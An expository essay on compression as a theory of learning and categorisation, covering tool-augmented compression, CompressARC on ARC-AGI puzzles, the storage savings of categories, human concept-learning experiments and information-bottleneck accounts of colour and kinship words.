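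The benchmark inputs were also short, at most 2,048 tokens. A model that predicts each step well can still produce a poor long output, because small errors build up. Delétang and colleagues saw this when they gave Chinchilla the left half of each row of a photograph and let it generate the right half. The continuations looked plausible near the given half and got worse further along. Planning many steps ahead with a world model has the same problem, which these correlations do not measure.

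### What a tool adds, in bits

A model with a search engine or a calculator can do things the model alone cannot. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, extend the compression measurement to the whole system by counting the bits a receiver still needs when it has the same model and tools as the sender.

In their simplest experiment, they reversed every line of about a megabyte of Wikipedia text. SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, needed 2.877 bits per byte to encode the backwards text. They then gave the sender and receiver a program that reverses lines. The sender restored the normal order and encoded the text with the same model, and the receiver decoded it and reversed the lines again. This took 0.742 bits per byte. The program saved 2.135 bits per byte, though it contains no knowledge of English.

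In chess, a program that lists the legal moves reduced the number of bits needed to record a move from 9.828 to 6.545. We would expect a reduction of that size if the model had been giving only about a tenth of its probability to legal moves. For questions that require looking things up, relevant documents reduced the average number of bits needed to record the answer from 24.46 to 6.17, while irrelevant ones reduced it only to 21.52.

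This way of counting can reveal progress that doesn't show up in success rates. If a new component raises the chance of producing the right output from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰, the system still almost always fails, but specifying the output now takes 10 bits instead of 100.

The bit counts depend on what the sender and receiver may share without counting it. They are a practical version of the conditional description length K(x|y), where y is the shared tools and documents. Leaving out the reversal program hardly changes the total, since it is only a few lines long, but a few paragraphs of documents take thousands of bits and save about 18 on one answer. If an answer sheet could also be shared without being counted, the system would need no bits.

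The measure also depends on what counts as success. In one experiment, Qin and Zhang compressed short stories into summaries from which the model could write an acceptable version again. A story took more bits when the judge was stricter about characters, events and endings. Using more computation to try 64 summaries and keep the best reduced the average from 292.1 bits to 127.5. Qin and Zhang describe the experiments as small and exploratory, so the individual figures are weak evidence about large systems in use.

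### Solving a puzzle by shortening it

All of these models were trained on enormous amounts of text before anyone measured them, so the comparisons cannot isolate the effect of shortening a description. CompressARC, which Isaac Liao and Albert Gu present in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, comes closer to isolating it because it has no training before it is given a puzzle.

The puzzles come from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change such as moving every object one cell to the right. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

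CompressARC looks for a short description of the whole puzzle, including the missing answer:

1. It starts with a block of random numbers and a small neural network with random weights.
2. The network turns the numbers into colour probabilities for every cell of every grid.
3. The program counts the bits needed to steer the random numbers away from pure noise, plus the bits needed to correct the forecasts wherever the true colour is known. The missing grid adds no correction cost.
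4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights and the distribution of the random numbers to reduce this total. After 2,000 steps, or about 20 minutes, the program reads its answer off the missing grid.

If one short rule explains all the known answers, applying it to the last grid needs no extra information, but making that grid an exception does. The shortest description should therefore tend to contain the correct answer.

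In one puzzle, the solver has to colour boxes by position: red at the top, blue at the bottom, green on the right and yellow on the left. The random numbers came in 18 blocks, and by the end of training 14 of the blocks carried no information. The other four stored the positions of the lines between the boxes and a table matching colours to directions. In some other runs, one of these four also ended up with no information, and the program then usually failed.

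The total leaves out the network's 76,000 weights. At 16 bits each, they would take about 1.2 million bits, while listing the colours of a 30-by-30 grid takes only about 3,000. Leaving the weights out makes gradient descent possible, because the remaining quantities change smoothly. But it could also let the network store the puzzle in its weights without adding to the total. Liao and Gu guard against this mainly by designing the network to treat all colours, rotations, reflections and orders of the examples alike, so that the program must generally encode any preference among them in the random numbers, which the total includes.

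CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles, with two guesses per puzzle. A conventional image network that also learned only from the examples in each puzzle solved 0.75% of the evaluation set. This large gap does not isolate the effect of compression, because the two networks have different designs. Liao and Gu built operations for directions, shifts and symmetry into CompressARC and used the training puzzles to refine it, so much of the knowledge needed to solve these puzzles was in the description language from the start.

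Other systems score far higher, although they learn from more data or face different sets of puzzles. A brute-force search through possible rules reached 40% without training. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small network that trains from scratch on all the puzzles together, with the test answers hidden, so it can apply what it learns from one puzzle to another. OpenAI's o3, a language model trained on internet-scale data, scored 87.5% in 2024. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the leading models had nearly reached human level on this benchmark by March 2026.

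Most of the competition has moved to a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner a year later scored 91.25%.

Compression has a smaller success there too. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present AlexNot, which uses no neural network and searches for the programs that best compress each puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles for $0.000035 each. Case and Danger treat compression as one of three ingredients. It measures how good a candidate program is, but search and pattern-matching have to find the candidates.

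| System | Learned from | Puzzles | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional image network | the puzzle itself | ARC-AGI-1, public | 0.75% |
| CompressARC | the puzzle itself | ARC-AGI-1, public | 20% |
| Brute-force rule search | nothing | ARC-AGI-1, private | 40% |
| Vakde's network | all the puzzles, test answers hidden | ARC-AGI-1, public | 44% |
| OpenAI o3 | internet-scale data | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 87.5% |
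| AlexNot | nothing | ARC-AGI-2, public | 13.33% |
| 2026 contest winner | not comparable | ARC-AGI-2, private | 91.25% |

Another leading entry in the 2026 contest took a very different approach from CompressARC. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that starts from a pretrained language model with 176 billion weights, over two million times as many as CompressARC has. Several copies write and test programs for a puzzle, and another step inspects and revises their answers. The system scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, which Frieder credits to a combination of design, training and methods of running the model rather than any single part.

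## Why does knowing an object's category save storage?

Many of the regularities a compressor can exploit are traits that occur together. A tree that bears acorns almost certainly also has hard wood and ridged bark, so a forester's record that lists all three for every tree is repetitive. *An introduction to modular induction* bases its case for categories on this repetition. With the category "oak", the forester can describe oaks in general once. The entry for each oak then needs only the label and whatever is particular to that tree, such as its height or a missing branch.

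The general description is the category's prototype, the stored pattern that its members share. The residual is the bits still needed to specify a member once we know its category. The prototype corresponds to the rule in the shop example and the residual to the exceptions, with one rule for each kind of tree.

### Points in thingspace

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, put the argument in geometrical form in a series of essays in 2008. One of them, *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, treats every object as a point in an imaginary space, "thingspace", with at least one dimension for each trait. A 70-gram robin sits at 70 on the mass dimension and has further coordinates for its volume, colour, shape and DNA. If we plot all the world's birds this way, robins, sparrows and pigeons form tight clusters close together, with penguins and ostriches further out. Most of the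 space is empty because most combinations of traits never occur.

A category is a dense region of this space, and it may have no exact definition. "Feathered flying things" excludes penguins, but a listener can still use it to find the right cluster. Knowing the category saves storage because a point in a dense region takes fewer bits to specify than a point in a nearly empty one.

*Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* (2008) uses the same reasoning to explain when a word is useful. Yudkowsky invents the word "wiggin" for a person with green eyes and black hair. Suppose a quarter of people have green eyes and three-eighths have black hair. Stating the two traits separately takes about 3.4 bits, 2 for the eyes and 1.4 for the hair. If the traits are unrelated, 3/32 of people have both, and an efficient code word for "wiggin" also takes about 3.4 bits, so the word saves nothing. If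 an eighth of people have both, the code word takes 3 bits, which saves about 0.4 bits.

The word "wiggin" could also be useful if green eyes and black hair are unrelated but people with both share some further trait, such as a taste for ketchup. Knowing that someone is a wiggin would then save bits in recording that trait. Yudkowsky calls the word "a lie" if it helps in neither way, because coining a word implies that it will help somebody make inferences or shorten messages.

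One reader objected that someone who collects vanadium and can only carry small rocks would find it useful to have a word, "Sparg", for small rocks that contain vanadium, even if size and vanadium content are unrelated. Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008) that the two traits do go together among the rocks this collector brings home. The answer works, but it shows that the relevant frequencies are those among the things someone has to record, which may differ from those in the world at large.

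### Eight thousand objects

To calculate the saving, suppose we record 100 yes/no traits for each of 8,000 objects, divided equally among eight kinds. Each kind has a prototype, and each trait is present in four of the eight prototypes, so half the objects have it. An object matches its kind's prototype on any given trait with probability 95%, and its departures from the prototype are independent of one another.

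Without categories, the record takes 8,000 × 100 = 800,000 bits. Coding each trait separately cannot shorten it, because a trait split evenly between two values has an entropy of one bit.

With categories, the record has three parts:

- Labels. Picking one of eight kinds takes 3 bits, or 24,000 bits for all the objects.
- Prototypes. Eight lists of 100 traits take 800 bits.
- Residuals. Whether a trait departs from the prototype is an event with probability 0.05. Its entropy is 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) + 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95), or about 0.286 bits. Over 800,000 entries that comes to about 229,100 bits.

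The total is about 253,900 bits, less than a third of the original, and nothing has been lost.

If we drop the residuals, the labels and prototypes take only 24,800 bits. A reader who assumes that every object matches its prototype gets 5% of the trait entries wrong, compared with 50% for someone who guesses without any record. Those 24,800 bits correct about 360,000 entries, or more than 14 entries per bit. Correcting the remaining 40,000 takes another 229,100 bits, or nearly 6 bits per entry. A learner with limited memory therefore has good reason to store only the labels and prototypes.

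*The Information-Processing Perspective on Categorization* (Martínez, 2024) shows the same bend in the curve with a smaller example. Nine yes/no traits of birds, such as having wings or laying eggs, each match a hidden yes/no state with probability 95%. Recording all nine traits without loss takes about 3.6 bits on average, but storing only the hidden state takes one bit and is enough to predict 95% of the traits correctly on average.

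Martínez asked which code makes the smallest average error for a given number of bits. The answer was a code that uses labels with prototypes, although he had not assumed that the code would use categories. In another example, points fall into four round clumps on a plane. The best 2-bit code sends one of four signals, and the receiver decodes each signal as the centre of a clump. Allowing forty signals at the same 2 bits would not reduce the error. In this example, the best codes use a fixed, finite set of signals until more bits are available than it takes to name the clump.

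### When a category does not pay

The example also shows what a category has to achieve. Let n be the number of objects, m the number of traits, k the number of equally common kinds, and h the number of bits each trait still takes once the kind is known. If each trait takes one bit without categories, then categories shorten the record when

m(1 − h) > log₂ k + km/n.

The left side is the storage the label saves on one object. The right side is the storage the label takes up plus the object's share of the prototypes' storage. In the example, 71.4 > 3 + 0.1, so the categories save far more storage than they use.

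Category labels save storage only if there are enough traits to predict. With four traits, the label takes 3 bits to store and saves 2.9, so a net saving requires at least five traits.

They also fail if members resemble their prototype too loosely. At a match rate of 50%, the label saves nothing. At 60%, it saves only 0.03 bits per trait, or 2.9 bits over all 100 traits, which is again fewer than the label takes to store.

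A kind with only one member never saves storage, because its prototype takes the same 100 bits as listing the object, and the label adds more. Two members are enough here, since together they save about 137 bits after subtracting their labels, which is more than the 100 bits needed for the prototype.

The saving also depends on how predictable the traits were beforehand. If 95% of the objects in every kind have some trait, an efficient code already needs only 0.286 bits per object to store it, and knowing the kind does not reduce that. Oaks and beeches both have leaves, for example, so that trait is no reason to put them in separate categories. The relevant quantity is the mutual information between the category and the traits, which is 1 − h for one trait.

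### Choosing the number of categories

A learner that does not know how many kinds there are can try different numbers and compare the total lengths. The table shows this comparison for the 8,000 objects.

| Categories | Labels | Prototypes | Residuals | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 800,000 | 800,100 |
| 4 (kinds merged in pairs) | 16,000 | 400 | 555,300 | 571,700 |
| 8 | 24,000 | 800 | 229,100 | 253,900 |
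| 16 (each kind split at random) | 32,000 | 1,600 | 229,100 | 262,700 |
| 8,000 (one for each object) | 103,700 | 800,000 | 0 | 903,700 |

Two kinds differ on about 57 of their 100 traits on average, so merging them raises the storage for each of those traits back to a full bit. Splitting a kind at random adds labels and prototypes without shortening the residuals. Giving every object its own category takes more storage than having no categories.

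Wallace and Boulton proposed this method in *An information measure for classification* (1968), ten years before Rissanen introduced minimum description length. Their message contains the number of classes, a dictionary of class labels, a description of each class, the label of every object, and finally each object's measurements in a code designed for its class. If the message left out the dictionary and the class descriptions, adding more classes would always shorten it. With them included, the message is shortest at a particular number of classes, so the user doesn't have to choose that number or an arbitrary level of similarity at which to stop.

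The same accounting determines how precisely to describe a class. Stating an average to more decimal places takes more bits, but a rough average makes the members' residuals longer. For a measurement with standard deviation σ in a class of n members, Wallace and Boulton found that it is best to round the average to the nearest multiple of σ√(12/n). That is one standard deviation for a class of 12 members and a tenth of a standard deviation for a class of 1,200.

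Wallace and Boulton tested a program based on this measure on about 30 measurements of 217 fur seal skulls from six species, without giving it the species or sex. The program divided the skulls into seven classes. One contained 59 of the 60 males of *A. tropicalis gazella*, and another contained 17 of its 18 females. But the program grouped two other species, *A. pusillus* and *A. doriferus*, together and divided them only by sex. The two species' average measurements seldom differed by more than 0.3 standard deviations, and Wallace and Boulton could hardly tell the skulls apart. The program also put seven young males of another species in a class made up mostly of females.

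I count this as a success for the method because the classes it found were real groups of similar skulls. But such groups may not match species. In seals, sex affects the skull more than some species differences do, so the classification that gave the shortest message differed from the zoologists' list.

More data can justify finer categories. Suppose one of our kinds contains two equally common varieties that differ on three traits. Splitting it saves 0.714 bits on each of those traits and adds one bit to the label, for a net saving of 1.14 bits per object. Storing the second prototype takes 100 bits, so the split shortens the total description only if there are at least 88 objects of that kind.

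*K\*-Means* (2025) adapts the idea to k-means, a standard clustering method that normally needs the user to supply the number of clusters, k. Its algorithm minimises the total bits needed to store each point's cluster label and displacement from the cluster's centre, and it also finds k. Every label has the same length, log₂ k bits.

### Why common categories have short names

Wallace and Boulton gave more common classes shorter labels. If one class makes up half the population and seven others share the rest equally, the common class's label takes 1 bit and the others take about 3.8 bits each. The average is 2.4 bits, compared with 3 if all eight labels were the same length.

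The Kraft inequality prevents us from making every label short, and *Entropy, and Short Codes* (2008) applies this to ordinary language. Yudkowsky's example is "chair", which has one syllable, while the narrower "recliner" and the broader "furniture" each have three. People use chairs for the same purpose and with the same movements, so they usually talk at that level. In real languages, common words tend to be shorter, but not always. A word for a rare danger may also need to be quick to say.

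Describing a category's boundary also takes storage. Specifying an arbitrary set of the 8,000 objects takes 8,000 bits, one yes or no for each object, while a prototype takes 100. *Superexponential Conceptspace* shows that forty yes/no traits allow about a trillion objects and two to the power of a trillion ways to divide them into members and non-members. A learner that treated all these divisions alike would have to see every possible object before it could say which belonged. Yudkowsky therefore adds that the boundaries around dense regions must be simple.

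### Who chose the axes?

The 8,000 objects came with a list of 100 traits. A learner that starts from camera pixels has no such list, and the arithmetic above does not show how to get one. *An introduction to modular induction* raises this objection to thingspace, arguing that an AI that does not yet know what mass, volume or DNA are has no reason to pay attention to them. Two oaks look alike to us, but an atom-by-atom comparison would reveal little of the resemblance.

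Even with the axes fixed, "dense" seems to require a measure of distance. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked which measure thingspace uses. Yudkowsky replied that some methods of drawing boundaries need no distance, and that those that do usually rescale each axis to have the same spread, which he called ad hoc. The commenter objected that rescaling doesn't settle which measure to use, and asked whether the point (2, 2, 2) is closer to (1, 1, 1) than (4, 1, 1) is. It is closer in a straight line, where the distances are 1.7 and 3. But if we add up the differences along each axis, both points are 3 away. Yudkowsky's map of the birds used distances that matched how similar birds seem to people. Those distances are fine for an illustration, but using them to explain why people sort birds as they do would be circular.

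The choice of which errors matter can change the categories completely. Martínez points out that if errors matter only when they misstate an object's distance from a particular spot, the best categories are rings around that spot. Two objects on opposite sides of a ring then belong to the same category, however far apart they are.

Counting shared traits does not avoid the problem. Satosi Watanabe's "theorem of the ugly duckling" says that if every possible predicate counts as a trait, any two distinct objects have equally many in common. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, describes a quicker version by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In an example with two swans and a duckling, membership in any group of them counts as a trait. Any two of the three belong together in exactly two groups, the pair and the trio, so the duckling is as similar to each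 swan as the swans are to each other. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treats the result as a form of relativity that comes from logic and language. Blumson avoids the absurd conclusion by giving more weight to natural or important properties.

Description length answers part of this objection. Wallace and Boulton's method compares an object with a class, rather than with another object, by calculating how probable the object's measurements would be for a member of that class. It then chooses the class boundaries that give the shortest message. But a person still has to choose the measurements. Judith King of the British Museum supplied the ones for the seals, and if her list had included the same length ten times under different names, that length would have counted ten times. Choosing the traits is part of choosing the language, and Solomonoff's predictor also depends on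 the choice of language.

How efficient a category is also depends on which objects exist. *Declustering, reclustering, and filling in thingspace* imagines a world full of "panguens", cold-climate animals that waddle on land, swim well and can all interbreed with penguins. Most of them are mammals. In that world, penguins would belong to the panguen cluster, although no penguin had changed. A commenter noted that categories based on descent would still hold, since new animals cannot alter a penguin's ancestry. A category that is efficient for existing animals may therefore be a poor guide to others that could exist.

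### Saving the same bits without categories

Correlated traits allow a shorter record, but the record need not contain categories. It could instead be a table that gives the probability of every combination of traits. This works for a handful of traits, but for 100 the table would need about 10³⁰ rows, while the eight prototypes have 800 entries in all.

Factor analysis is a more serious rival. It describes each object by its position on a few continuous scales, and Wallace and Boulton themselves mention it as another way to exploit the uneven spread of points. Lubke and Neale warn that a model with five continuous factors will probably seem to fit a population made of six classes. This is because the centres of six classes always lie in a flat space of five dimensions, just as two points lie on a line and three on a plane. Conversely, an analyst who assumes classes may find several in a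 population that only varies smoothly. *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile model* (2011) confirms that the two kinds of model imply equivalent breakdowns of the covariances, though fitting them to data does not generally give the same estimates.

Covariances alone may therefore not distinguish kinds from scales, but the total length often does. Our eight kinds would need up to seven scales. Even at one bit per scale, an object's position would take 7 bits, while its label takes 3. The scales could match the label only if the code also recorded that just eight positions occur, which amounts to listing the kinds. Compression favours categories when objects form clumps, but for something that varies smoothly, such as the age of an oak, one number is shorter than a label for each of many narrow age groups.

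A good predictor can encode an object's traits without a label, by forecasting each trait from the earlier ones and using arithmetic coding. The first few traits would take about a bit each. After ten or so, the pattern would usually fit only one kind of object, and the remaining traits would take about 0.286 bits each. The total would be close to the 31.6 bits per object that a label plus a residual takes.

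### The category as a latent variable

This label-free code still depends on the kinds. In the example, the earlier traits affect the best forecast only through the probabilities they give to each of the eight kinds, so a predictor needs to store only those probabilities for the object. The kind is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity assumed in order to explain what several observations have in common.

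Yudkowsky (2008), in *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes*, illustrates this with five traits: speaking a language, having ten fingers, wearing clothes, having red blood and being vulnerable to hemlock. Each is evidence for the others, so something that speaks Chinese probably wears clothes. But once we know that something is human, most of these connections disappear. For example, learning that a person has lost a finger doesn't change how likely they are to wear clothes.

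We can check this with the 8,000 objects. If two traits match in every prototype, both yes or both no, then across the population, knowing one saves about 0.55 bits in recording the other. Once we know an object's kind, knowing one trait saves nothing in recording the other, because the object's departures from its prototype are unrelated to each other. The 100 traits form 4,950 pairs, and a single label for the object's kind accounts for the connections in all of them.

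Within a category, real traits are only nearly independent. Yudkowsky says the assumption of independence "usually isn't quite true" and recommends it because it simplifies the calculation so much. A tall oak tends to have a thick trunk, since both come with age, so height and girth are still correlated among oaks. Wallace and Boulton's seal program also assumed that measurements within a class were uncorrelated, and they suggest that the skulls' ages explain many of its misclassifications. Adding a second latent variable for age would shorten the tree and skull records if it saved more space than it took to store.

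The same idea offers a way to find the axes. In the comments on Zack Davis's *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*, the researcher John Wentworth argues that thingspace is a metaphor with no standard set of dimensions, and that conditional independence is the mathematics behind it. He applies it to whole objects as well as to their traits. If we already know everything that trees have in common, we learn nothing more about one tree by examining another. Davis asks how a learner gets from camera pixels to traits, and whether it is enough to look for transformations of the pixels that produce this independence. Wentworth answers yes, roughly, and adds that a learner can repeat the step on the resulting features to find higher-level ones.

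That is more a plausible research programme than a solution. There are too many possible transformations to search them all in practice, so a learner needs some idea of what to look for. Another commenter cited pi-GAN, an image generator that learns three-dimensional shapes from flat pictures because its designers built in the assumption that pictures come from three-dimensional scenes.

Several latent variables may also be worth storing for the same object. Davis observes that dolphins cluster with fish on some traits and with mammals on others. Grouping dolphins with fish shortens a record of body shapes and habitats, while grouping them with mammals shortens a record of lungs, blood and milk. Someone who needs both records can give each dolphin two labels.

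## Do human concepts follow the shortest description?

The storage argument explains why categories would help a learner with limited memory, but it does not show that people form categories this way. If they do, a category should be easier to learn when its description is shorter. Psychologists can test this with artificial categories, whose description lengths are easy to measure.

### Which categories are hard to learn

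In 1961 the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins studied categories built from three yes/no features. For example, objects might be small or large, black or white, and square or triangular. That gives eight objects, and 70 ways to choose four of them to form a category. Many of these categories have the same structure and differ only in which features or values they use, so grouping these together leaves six types. People found Type I the easiest to learn, followed by Type II. Types III, IV and V were about equally difficult, and Type VI was the hardest.

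*Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) showed that this order matches the length of a logical formula for each type. The formulas use only "and", "or" and "not", and a formula's length is the number of times features appear in it. Listing the four members in full gives a length of 12, with three features for each object.

| Type | Example | Length according to Feldman | Shortest possible length |
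|---|---|---|---|
| I | small things | 1 | 1 |
| II | small black things and large white things | 4 | 4 |
| III | small squares and black triangles | 6 | 4 |
| IV | things with at least two of the features small, black and square | 6 | 5 |
| V | small things except the white triangle, plus the large white triangle | 6 | 6 |
| VI | things with an even number of the features large, white and triangular | 10 | 10 |

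Feldman simplified the formulas with approximate methods, because finding the shortest one is computationally intractable in general. These methods missed some shorter formulas. Type III, for instance, needs only the four mentions in "small and square, or black and triangular". Type II also needs four, but people find it easier than Type III, so formula length matches difficulty less exactly than it first appeared.

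The six types also test the idea that people learn categories only by their prototypes. All the members of Type IV resemble the small black square, which is an obvious prototype. Type II has no prototype, since each feature appears in exactly half its members. People still find Type II easier to learn than Type IV, which suggests that they look for rules as well as typical members.

Feldman then tested 41 types of category, with three or four features and two to four members. The 215 participants saw drawings of "amoebas" whose nuclei varied in features such as shape and shading. They viewed all the members and non-members of a category on one screen for 10 to 20 seconds, then classified each amoeba from memory. Accuracy fell as the formulas got longer. People also did better when the smaller of the two groups was labelled "examples". Together, the two factors explained about half the variance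 in accuracy. Feldman attributes the rest to unknown strategies and ways of processing the examples.

The result depends on the language in which the formulas are written. If the language also had a symbol for "one or the other but not both", Type VI would take only three mentions, one fewer than Type III, yet people find Type VI the hardest of the six. How hard people find a concept therefore matches its description length in some languages but not in others, and the experiments are partly evidence about which language people use.

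Natural languages offer a similar clue. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, discuss a proposed rule under which no language has a simple word, like "some", "every" or "most", that means "an even number of". As cases are added, a statement with "some" stays true once it becomes true, but one with "an even number of" switches between true and false every time. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik argue that languages avoid such meanings because they are harder to learn, and find that artificial neural networks have the same difficulty.

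### Rules with exceptions, prototypes and remembered examples

In *The logic of human learning* (2000), a commentary on Feldman's experiments, Chater asked how far the result would extend beyond logical categories. Fass and Feldman tested features that vary continuously in *Categorization Under Complexity* (2002). Fourteen people played 12 five-minute video games in which they had to destroy enemy spaceships and land friendly ones. The ships differed in the height of a tube and the radius of a pod, and Fass and Feldman divided the square defined by these two measurements into a grid of 16 cells. In each game, ships from four of the cells were either all friendly or all enemy, and ships from the other twelve were the opposite.

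They measured each category with the minimum description length rule, using a language of rectangles. The language has ten sizes of rectangle, and a two-by-two block can go in nine places, so specifying its size and position takes log₂(10 × 9), or about 6.5 bits. A single cell can go in 16 places and takes about 7.3 bits, so listing four scattered cells would take 29.3 bits. It is often shorter to name one large rectangle and then specify which cells inside it belong, like the rule with exceptions for the shop's opening days.

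The 12 descriptions ranged from 6.3 to 26.9 bits, and players did worse on categories with longer descriptions. Description length explained 38% of the variance in performance. When Fass and Feldman used the rule to predict individual decisions during a game, the correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.51, depending on the category. They consider it premature to conclude that people build this particular code.

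According to *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, however, most contemporary theories of how people learn categories assume that people store individual examples and avoid summarising them. Imel and Zaslavsky (2024), in *Optimal compression in human concept learning*, model learning as lossy compression with an adjustable limit on the bits used for each example. The model stores prototypes when the limit is low and every example separately when there is no limit, so evidence that people remember examples is not in itself evidence against compression.

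Imel and Zaslavsky fitted two parameters of the compression model to human answers. It explained 93% of the variance in a classic experiment with drawings of rockets, and 82% in one with ellipses of varying shape and brightness. Two older models explain over 99% of the variance in the ellipse experiment, but they have more adjustable parameters. The compression model also fails to predict that Type II is easier than Types III, IV and V.

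*A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues, 2026) presents another account, which explains three classic experiments as well as or better than four older models. These successes make compression a serious theory of concept learning. But these accounts have one or two parameters to fit, and length can be measured in several ways, so moderate agreement with the data does not show that people look for the shortest description.

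### Fewest bits for what matters

The experimenter decides in advance which amoebas belong to each species, but no one sets the boundaries of a color word like "blue" that way. A speaker who says "blue" also leaves out the exact shade. To judge such a word, we need a theory of lossy compression that specifies which details are worth keeping.

The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999, provides one. It looks for the code that uses the fewest bits for a given amount of relevant information. Let M be what a speaker has in mind, W the word, and U whatever the listener needs to know about. The best way of naming things minimises

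I(M;W) − β I(W;U),

where I is mutual information. The first term is the complexity of the vocabulary, the number of bits a word carries about what the speaker has in mind. The second is its accuracy, the number of bits the word carries about what matters. The number β determines how much complexity a bit of accuracy is worth.

Suppose there are four equally common kinds of mushroom, two of them poisonous, and people only care which ones are safe. Giving each kind its own name uses 2 bits and preserves 1 bit of information about safety. Two names, one for the safe kinds and one for the poisonous kinds, use 1 bit and preserve the same 1 bit. Two names for brown and white mushrooms also use 1 bit, but they preserve nothing about safety if each colour includes one safe kind and one poisonous kind. With β = 2, the three vocabularies score 0, −1 and 1. Lower scores are better, so the vocabulary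 based on safety is the best of the three.

This test differs from minimum description length because the bottleneck counts the bits in each use of a word but leaves out the length of the dictionary. A category with a very complicated boundary can therefore count as efficient, even if it would take a long time to learn.

### Colour names

In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) applied the bottleneck to English and 110 languages of non-industrialised societies, using the names native speakers had given to each of 330 colour chips. The researchers represented what a speaker has in mind as a blurred patch of colour around the chip, in a space where nearby points look alike. A word is accurate if a listener who knows the language can use it to reconstruct the patch well, so confusing two similar blues matters much less than confusing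 blue with yellow.

For each level of complexity, they calculated the highest accuracy that any vocabulary could reach. For each language, they then chose the value of β that put it closest to this limit. On average, languages fell short of the optimum by 0.18 bits, according to the workshop version of the study, *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018). When they instead measured complexity by the number of colour terms, as an earlier theory had done, the average shortfall was 0.70.

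A small shortfall would mean little if almost any vocabulary came close to the limit. To check, Zaslavsky and colleagues made 39 altered versions of each language, shifting all the colour categories in a version around the hue circle by the same amount. For 93% of the languages, the real version had a better trade-off than every altered one. The category boundaries in real languages therefore seem well placed. But the altered versions keep the general layout of the categories, so this check does not compare real languages with completely different ways of dividing up colours. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik point out that the choice of imaginary languages for comparison is a substantive assumption.

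The optimal vocabularies have blurred boundaries, as real colour words do. As β rises, they split into more categories in sudden steps, which resembles how languages gain colour words in an older theory. Small changes in β alone account for much of the variation between languages.

The calculation requires an assumption about how often people talk about each colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated this from the naming data, which could have made the fit look better than it is, so they tested the estimate on languages they had left out when making it. The results were similar.

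Efficient colour names do not show that individual people have a special mechanism for compression. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues trained pairs of networks to play a game in which one had to tell the other which colour it had seen. The networks' vocabularies balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do. This depended on the networks communicating with discrete symbols. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) attributes the efficiency of human colour names to the way languages change as people learn them from one another and use them.

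### Words for relatives

In *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019), Zaslavsky and colleagues extended the approach to names for containers and animals, and found that the container names were also near-optimal. Words for relatives show why such results should be interpreted carefully.

*On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (Le, Lindeman and Alhama, 2025) covers English, Dutch, Spanish and Vietnamese. Le and colleagues searched large collections of text for phrases such as "my mother" to estimate how often people refer to each of 32 relatives. Speakers can easily tell their mother from their aunt, so the kinship model leaves out the perceptual blur used in the colour model. The listener has to identify the exact relative the speaker means, with no partial credit for a close guess.

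With this change, the limit takes a very simple form. If H is the entropy of the relative and C is the complexity of the vocabulary, the listener's average loss L, in bits, satisfies

L ≥ H − C.

The two sides are equal whenever the listener guesses with the correct probabilities. English uses "brother" for both elder and younger brothers. If people mention both equally often, the listener lacks one bit of information about which one the speaker means. A language with two words would remove that loss but add one bit of complexity, so both languages lie exactly on the limit.

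A language with absurd categories can score as well as one with sensible categories. Suppose people mention a mother, a father, an elder brother and a younger brother equally often. Using one word for parents and another for brothers gives one bit of complexity and one bit of loss. Using one word for "mother or younger brother" and another for "father or elder brother" gives the same figures. Le and colleagues themselves warn that a vocabulary can be optimal in this sense and too ambiguous to be useful.

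When Le and colleagues assumed an ideal listener, all four languages lay on the limit, as the formula guarantees. The languages moved away from it as the simulated listeners made more errors. Their positions along the limit also differed. Relative to the needs of its speakers, Vietnamese had lower complexity and higher loss than the three European languages. But "optimal" is a much weaker claim here than for colours, where words that group similar things together bring a language closer to the limit.

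A 2012 study of kinship by Charles Kemp and Terry Regier came closer to testing the shortest description. They built definitions from basic relations such as "parent" and "female", and measured a language's complexity by the number of rules needed to define its terms. By this measure, too, kinship vocabularies lay near the best trade-off. Le and colleagues object that these definitions have no basis in data. Their objection again concerns the choice of description language.

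### Details that can go

People may also compress their beliefs about causes. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Building Compressed Causal Models of the World*, describe a pigeon that pecks at red targets and nothing else. "Red targets make it peck" is a shorter account than one that separates scarlet from other reds, and it predicts the pecking just as well. If the pigeon pecked only at scarlet targets, the shorter account would lose information.

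Whether that loss matters depends on what somebody has to decide. A parent might explain a toddler's tantrums by whether the child napped, or by how many minutes the child slept. The minutes may predict tantrums better. But if the parent would cancel an outing only when the child had not napped, knowing the minutes would never change the decision. Kinney and Lombrozo measure the value of a detail by how much it can improve the outcomes of the decisions a person expects to make.

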